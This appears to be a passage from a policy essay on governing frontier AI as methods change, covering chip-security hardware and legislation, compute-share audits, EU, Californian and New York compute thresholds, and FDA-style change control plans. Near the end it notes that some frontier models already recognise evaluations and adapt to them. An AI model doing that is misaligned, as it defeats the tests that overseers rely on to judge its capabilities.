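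Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if work started now, it would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. If the chance of a major change in AI methods were 30% a year, the chance of avoiding one during even the shorter period would be only 27%. Building today's rules permanently into the hardware would therefore be unwise.

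Other approaches would be faster to deploy but less secure. Manufacturers could update the firmware of chips already in use so that the chips needed occasional authorisation to keep running. Firmware is harder to replace than ordinary software, but someone with physical access might still get around it. Engineers could also replace a removable part, such as the network card. Petrie and Aarne consider this promising because the card already handles traffic between servers and a company other than the chipmaker can make it. A modified card would also be easier to carry over to new kinds of AI chip than circuits inside the chip, as long as the new chips still communicated through a standard card.

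### US chip-security legislation in 2026

The Chip Security Act, the US bill that has come closest to requiring such technology, is much more modest. It is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and doesn't require anyone to check what a chip computes. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March. By July, Senate leaders planned to attach it to the annual defence bill with two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

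Support grew in November amid a controversy over NVIDIA and China. Talking Points Memo (2026) covered Republican backing for tighter export controls and raised the possibility of a veto-proof majority. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the final package.

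In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the committee's text of the bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count. Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since the people being inspected could otherwise remove incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

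The broad definition lets officials change methods without a new law, which should help the bill last. But the first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. More advanced techniques would have to wait for an assessment due within two years, and the department would then have up to two more years to require them. The department might therefore not require better protection until about four years after enactment, and it could decide not to require it at all.

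The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't comment. NVIDIA already sells a tool that lets customers monitor chips across data centres, and this tool could indicate which country a chip is in.

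The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that a location feature could make chips less secure. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding a location check would require little technical change. The objection is much stronger against a feature that can switch a chip off. Foster plans a bill of that kind for 2027, which would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect.

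### Counting chip-hours by purpose

Companies could also report how they use their chips, which would require no new hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that each AI company regularly disclose what share of its computing goes to each purpose and have an outside auditor check the figures. The measure adds up chip-hours across the company, so it doesn't depend on the size of any single training run. A developer that replaced one large run with 20 smaller ones would report the same share.

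The company would first log every job, recording the user, chip type, time and, where relevant, the model and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capabilities work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of a random sample of its other research projects.

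Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company, before and after it moves computing away from capabilities research.

| Purpose | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
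| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In Larsen and Dean's (2026) *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, computing that contributes to capabilities falls from 66% to 20% of the total. The blog version includes a rough estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

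A company could also increase the amount of compute it uses for capabilities work while staying under a cap on the share. If it doubled its chips every year, that work would have as much compute as before the cap in about 21 months, and better algorithms too.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about computing done outside the company and capabilities work labeled as something else. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities work could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

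Random sampling would help detect mislabelled projects. If a tenth of the computing in the "other research" category were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects, drawn in proportion to their computing, would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were only 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work.

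The log itself should survive a change of paradigm fairly well, since any system that runs on chips uses chip-hours. The classifications are less secure:

- **Customer service and training.** A system that kept learning while people used it would do both at once. In the "after" column, the capabilities share would jump from 20% to 71% if all customer use fed back into training.
- **Safety and capabilities research.** If AI systems did most of the research, one agent might switch between the two many times in an hour, and work on understanding a new architecture could easily improve it.
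- **Monitoring.** A monitor built into the model would share its computation, so the company couldn't log the two separately.
- **The common unit.** A chip's relative speed depends on the work. In the discussion backslashN started about Anthropic's training compute, Vladimir Nesov notes that NVIDIA's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas the usual ratio on older chips is 2. A change in the preferred format could make the conversion rates wrong by a factor of about two.

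The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also considers rules based on assessed risk. These would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and would depend less on how a company used its chips. But auditors can count chip-hours, while risk assessments are subjective and so easier for a careless or malicious government to misuse.

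### Whether dangerous AI will still need many chips

All these proposals assume that dangerous AI takes many specialised chips. Distributed training challenges the further assumption that those chips must be in large clusters. In ordinary training, groups of chips exchange updates after every step. Suppose each site has to send 200 gigabytes, enough for two bytes for each of 100 billion weights, over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The transfer takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend 94% of their time waiting. If each site instead trains on its own for 500 steps between exchanges, they wait only 3% of the time. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more computing to get an equally good model.

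Spreading a project across many sites makes limits on links much less effective and makes the project harder to spot from its buildings or electricity use. But it doesn't reduce the total number of chips, so location checks, licences to operate and company-wide counts of chip-hours would still cover ten sites with 4,000 chips each, provided that all the chips were in the system.

More efficient algorithms are a more serious threat, because they reduce the total computation needed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, so some of the margin has already gone. Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26, and that reproducing it with methods discovered since would still take about 10^26. But some plans for an international agreement would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that officials are monitoring every cluster large enough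 to use them. If clusters too small to be monitored become sufficient, publication would also help covert projects.

Suppose a capability takes 40,000 chips running for three months today. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, 1,000 chips will be able to do the same work in the same time about two years from now. If they become 2.8 times as efficient each year, that will take about three and a half years. Both periods are shorter than the 3.7 years that built-in hardware would need, at best, to displace older chips. Such hardware would therefore probably arrive too late to control the capabilities of today's leading models, though it could still govern later, more demanding ones.

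Some controls would not cover non-standard hardware. Petrie and colleagues expect that determined groups will always find some chips without guarantee processors, including stockpiled chips and consumer graphics cards. A state with its own chip factories could leave an agreement by making unrestricted chips. An AI paradigm that ran well on ordinary processors would be even harder to govern, because there are far too many of those processors to register.

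However, companies need chips for experiments and mass use as well as for training. A group with few chips may be able to copy a method long before it could have discovered it by experiment. If one chip can run 20 agents at once, running a million agents takes 50,000 chips, however little computing power it took to train the model. A group with 1,000 chips could run only 20,000 agents, though that could be more than enough for a serious cyberattack.

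The assumption is therefore likely to hold longest at the frontier and for very large deployments. It is already weaker for copying existing models, and weakest for harm that takes only a few copies. This is a reason to buy the cheap and general parts of a chip-control system first. A register of who owns each advanced chip and where it is would depend very little on how AI is built, and officials can't easily reconstruct these records once the chips have changed hands several times. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep such records for exported chips. Rehman argues that the Act should require them, because they could later help to verify a treaty.

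## How laws provide for their own revision

Unlike a chip that has already been sold, a law can be amended at any time, but legislatures are slow, so the people who draft AI laws often include a faster way to revise them. They may set a date for a review, let an agency change a number, or leave the detail to a technical standard that engineers can rewrite. Each of these is a kind of real option, and the wording of the law determines who holds it, what they can change and what happens if they do nothing.

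### The EU's presumption and the power to change it

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists two ways for a model to qualify. It can be shown to have these capabilities in an evaluation using suitable tools and benchmarks, or the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

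Under the capability test, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its provider can contest this. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider has to argue from what the model can do. The provider therefore has to show that a model above the threshold is not a systemic risk, while the Commission has to show that a model below it is.

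For models below the line, Annex XIII of the European Union's Act gives the Commission seven criteria to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including autonomy, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools
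- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end users

Parameters, data and compute describe how developers built models when legislators wrote the Act. A distilled model, or one that gets its depth by repeating layers, could have low values for all three. The two measures of reach don't depend on AI methods, though they miss a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission can revise this list too.

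The European Commission can revise parts of the AI Act through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer document from the Commission, states that the Commission can adjust the number, introduce further thresholds, or both.

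The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, restates the procedure. The Commission adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the change within three months or extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

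A wait of at most six months is tolerable even at the current pace. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, which is small compared with the tenfold changes people usually propose.

The direction in which the threshold should move is less clear. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the Act's explanation of the threshold, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that definition, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve, but fall as algorithms improve. If it rises, a model could lose its systemic-risk status without becoming any less dangerous.

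The same recital partly answers Caputo's doubt that "cumulative" training compute could cover reasoning models. It counts every activity meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples, so reinforcement learning seems to count too. The doubt remains justified for inference compute, which users add after deployment. Caputo also objected that the Act regulates "models" when the risk may come from systems and agents. The 2026 amendments help a little by giving the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but the systemic-risk duties still attach to the model.

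### What the EU has amended so far

Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in July that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal note that listed the threshold review among the year's priorities and work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items to de-prioritise.

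*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The text in force at the end of July still had the original threshold.

Meanwhile, the legislators amended much of the rest of the Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and education, but did not change Article 51. Since an ordinary law that needed votes in both Parliament and the Council took effect in that time, while the supposedly faster power went unused, the length of the procedure can't have been the main obstacle.

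Disagreement about the right threshold is a more likely one. An EU official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons observed that many models probably exceed the current threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute. No single number can both exclude the unremarkable models and include the frontier models trained with less compute. Industry lobbyists have asked for 10^26, which would exempt many unremarkable models. It would also exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic trained in 2026, including some at the frontier, unless the Commission designated them individually.

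The EU AI Act sets no specific date for reviewing its compute threshold. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to reconsider the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but the first general review of the Act isn't due until August 2029, five years after it entered into force.

One of the provisions with an annual review changed in 2026, when legislators banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union mentioned the yearly review duty when it explained the ban, but it also described an urgent need created by the spread of "nudification" apps. The ban is therefore weak evidence that review clauses lead to revision, because public alarm might have produced it without one.

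### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets one threshold for models and another for developers. A frontier model is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report serious safety incidents and publish a report with each new frontier model.

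Adding up all the stages of training avoids a problem in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, that bill set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. A state agency would have had to update both thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, and judge how the balance between initial training and fine-tuning was changing.

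Anthropic's disclosure shows that SB 53 still has a gap. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but it must publish a report with a new model only if that model also exceeds that threshold. A developer could therefore release a leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without having to publish a report, though its framework and its employees' whistleblower protections would remain in place.

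California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether technical developments call for new definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only send recommendations to the legislature, whereas the EU gave its agency the power to act but set no deadline.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a smaller model could be covered even if it cost less than $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to bring it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.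 The agreement also set up an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and report annually, and these reports could be a regular occasion to revisit the definitions.

### Four ways to draft a duty

Both American laws combine approaches that are easier to judge separately. One is to set a fixed number and grant a power to revise it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the best case for this approach, largely for Heim and Koessler's reasons, and recommends that every threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The EU has had both a threshold and an updating mechanism since 2024, so the main objection is that somebody has to use the mechanism.

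Legislators could instead tie duties to what a model can do. Capability is much closer to what they worry about, and testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack makes sense whatever its architecture. But officials can't know which models are capable until someone tests them, and they can't test every model. Caputo expected that regulators would therefore fall back on the compute figure, or on a general sense of which companies matter. That would work less well once a new method let more companies reach the frontier. Even when a model is tested, failing the test doesn't prove that it lacks the capability.

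A third approach regulates the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In their proposal, features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development, would trigger regulation. Security, internal use of unreleased models and the handling of algorithmic secrets concern the whole company, so a rule about a particular model fits them poorly. A company-based trigger also needs no revision when developers change how they divide computing between pretraining and later stages.

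A law that applies only to large developers can miss a small one with a dangerous model. Revenue is an especially poor measure of size for new companies, which can raise billions of dollars before they sell anything. A threshold based on research spending would cover those companies, but accountants can disagree about what counts as AI research, and a group might split the work between legally separate firms.

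The table applies three of these triggers to invented developers.

| Developer | More than 10^26 operations | Test for dangerous capabilities | Revenue above $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large company with a frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Missed | Caught, if the test works | Caught |
| Start-up without revenue that trains a dangerous model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Caught | Caught, if the test works | Missed |
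| Small firm that distils a dangerous model cheaply | Missed | Caught, if anyone thinks to test it | Missed |
| Large company with an old and harmless model | Missed, correctly | Missed, correctly | Caught unnecessarily |

California applies its heaviest duties only to developers that meet both the compute and the revenue test, so a start-up that meets only the compute test is exempt from them. A law that applied to developers meeting either test would cover more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. That is usually the better trade-off if a closer look takes little effort, as it should when the test is only a first filter.

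The remaining approach is to write broad principles into law and let standards fill in the details. The European Commission presents this as one of the AI Act's strengths. The Act sets requirements for results, and industry-led standards and codes of practice supply the technical solutions, so engineers can update those solutions without amending the law. Some of the Act's categories are also broad. The Omnibus added a list of AI types for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The list covers systems that aren't neural networks, since it includes symbolic AI, several kinds of machine learning and a residual category for emerging technologies. The Commission can amend it as technology changes.

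Standards have been the slowest part of the Act to arrive. The Commission first proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, saying that delays would raise companies' costs. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, moving the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the EU for mostly giving itself more time. A principle may well outlast several paradigms, but companies can't comply with much confidence until standards specify what it requires.

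Another objection is democratic. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that a standards committee turns ideas such as fairness and human oversight into technical specifications without the public debate that produced the law. Engineers may be the right people to decide how to measure a false-alarm rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many false alarms the public should accept.

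### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to medical software in advance, an approach none of these laws uses. The software's maker normally needs a new review for a significant modification, which suits a pacemaker better than a program that improves with retraining. Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the product. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the plan's two core parts, a list of the changes the maker expects to make and a protocol for making them safely. The FDA's current guidance adds an assessment of the benefits and risks.

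Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

1. The company lists the changes it expects, which are retraining on new images and supporting two more brands of X-ray machine.
2. It writes the protocol. Each new version must run on 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs that the company has kept out of training, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate must be above 85%. A similar rule limits false alarms.
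3. It explains what could go wrong, such as worse results for children, and how the tests would reveal it.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original software and approves both.
5. A year later, the company retrains the software. The new version finds 364 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 91%, with an interval from about 88% to 94%. If it also passes the false-alarm test, the company can release it, record the results and tell hospitals what has changed, without a new application.
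6. The company then wants the software to detect pneumonia too. The plan doesn't include this, so the company has to apply to the FDA in the usual way.

The last step is the most relevant to a paradigm change. When developers do something nobody foresaw, a compute threshold may stop applying to them, but under a change control plan, an unforeseen change goes to full review. The FDA therefore only has to describe the changes it is comfortable with and doesn't have to predict the next method.

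Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, from criminal sentencing tools to frontier developers' voluntary promises, and called the FDA's plans for agreeing on changes in advance "the most transferable innovation in the sample". Frontier developers could agree in advance on capability thresholds, test methods and the conditions for outside review. Some already have roughly similar safety policies, but Rost notes that they enforce these themselves, without the external check that makes the FDA's plans valuable.

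A plan for a frontier model might let a developer release updates freely as long as the model's time horizon without written reasoning stayed below 10 minutes and its monitorability score stayed above 0.7. GPT-5.5, with a horizon of about 3 minutes, would have met the first condition. GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, would have gone to outside review, whether or not anyone outside OpenAI knew about its recurrent depth.

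Rost's comparison provides limited support for such a large transfer. A single analyst made all the ratings, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but most were narrow programs that reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI. Rost accepts that the approach stops working when a system can recognise the evaluation and adapt to it. A lung detector doesn't do this, but some frontier models already do.

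Small permitted changes can also add up. If every update may lower the detection rate by one percentage point compared with the previous version, ten updates could take it from 91% to 81%. The protocol should therefore compare each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. The method also depends on a company needing permission to sell the first version. Neither the EU nor California requires advance approval of a frontier model, so legislators would have to create that power before anyone could approve changes under it.

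The EU will have something similar for high-risk systems. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, a change requires a new assessment if it alters the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance and the original assessment did not foresee it. That rule doesn't extend to the systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models.

### Whether built-in revision works

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, a 2010 survey by Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen, found only a handful of examples of planned adaptation in American environmental, health and safety regulation. To count, a programme had to both commit itself to revising its rules as knowledge improved and take steps to produce that knowledge. Agencies often had the power to revise a rule, but much less often had a plan for learning whether they should.

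Air quality is one of the better cases. The US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main pollution standards every five years, starting in 1980. The agency should have finished nine reviews of its standard for airborne particles by the end of 2020, but it finished only five, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, and a health charity had to sue to get the second. Still, four of the five changed the standard, and the first two changed what the agency measured. As research linked smaller particles to disease, the agency switched from measuring all suspended particles to those smaller than 10 micrometres, then added a standard for those smaller than 2.5 micrometres. The reviews ran late, but they corrected a measure that had become a poor guide to harm, and a compute threshold needs the same kind of correction.

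Several things made this possible. The law set a date for the review, so campaigners could go to court when the agency missed it. Scientists were studying the health effects, partly with public money. The review also covered what to measure as well as where to set the limit. Article 51 of the AI Act similarly allows the measure to change, since the Commission can add benchmarks, but it sets no date for a review.

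A required review can still be a formality. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office studied nine federal agencies and found that voluntary reviews led to changes more often than reviews required by law. This may be partly because an agency that volunteers to review a rule often already suspects a problem with it. Still, the finding is a reason not to count completed reviews as evidence of adaptation, as are the defence programmes that met a planning requirement on paper without comparing costs and benefits.

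Sunset clauses put more pressure on legislators, because the law lapses on a set date unless they renew it. The best-known American example, the Patriot Act of 2001, expanded surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. Those two lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another renewal. One law can't show how often sunset clauses lead to either outcome, but neither looks much like careful revision based on evidence.

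The effect of a revision clause depends heavily on what happens when nobody acts. An EU threshold stays where it is. A law with a sunset clause expires, along with duties such as incident reporting that might still be useful. Under a change control plan, the developer has to wait for a review. Legislators could apply a sunset clause to a law's numerical threshold alone. For example, a compute threshold could automatically fall by a factor of ten if officials hadn't reviewed it within two years. Companies would then have a reason to want the review to happen on time, and the duties would continue in the meantime.

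A revision clause does not protect a rule that has lost political support. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Secretary to replace its initial 10^26 threshold with a better one, but President Trump revoked the whole order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Certainty, staff and lobbying

Developers fairly object to rules that change often, because a company plans a large training run long in advance and wants to know at the start which duties will apply at the end. One compromise is to publish a schedule of changes. Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10^26 operations and let it fall by a factor of 2.8 each year, which is one of the estimates for algorithmic progress. After three years the threshold would be about 4.6 × 10^24. If algorithms had really improved sixfold each year, the right threshold would be about 4.6 × 10^23, so the scheduled one would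 be ten times too high. An unchanged threshold would be 216 times too high. The schedule would therefore be much closer than a fixed number, and every company could read it in advance. It would suit a law meant to cover a fixed level of capability better than it would suit the EU's law, whose standard changes with the leading models.

Revising the rules also takes staff. The EU had an evaluation unit of 36 people when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If tens of models have passed the threshold, that is around one person per model, before counting the work of improving the threshold or designating models below it. In October, Uuk (2026) was still reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Omnibus entitles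 the AI Office to "adequate resources", but subject to the usual budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed. Raising the threshold would give the staff fewer models to examine, which is a practical argument for doing so but is unrelated to how dangerous the excluded models are.

Officials who can make rules stricter can usually also relax them, which gives lobbyists a small group to persuade. France and Germany argued for a higher EU threshold on behalf of their own firms, while Anthropic has asked for a lower one for large developers. Either could be right, but officials should consider the interests behind each position. Standards committees and codes of practice are open to the same lobbying, because companies have the technical knowledge and the staff to attend every meeting. Rost cites criticism that the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose models favoured industry over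 civil society.

Legislators can limit this by requiring an agency to publish the evidence for each change to a threshold, and for each decision to leave one unchanged. For the AI Act, that would mean a yearly list of models trained with more and less than 10^25 operations, with their results on a common set of capability tests. If strong models kept appearing below the threshold, the Commission would have to explain publicly why a change was not yet "necessary".
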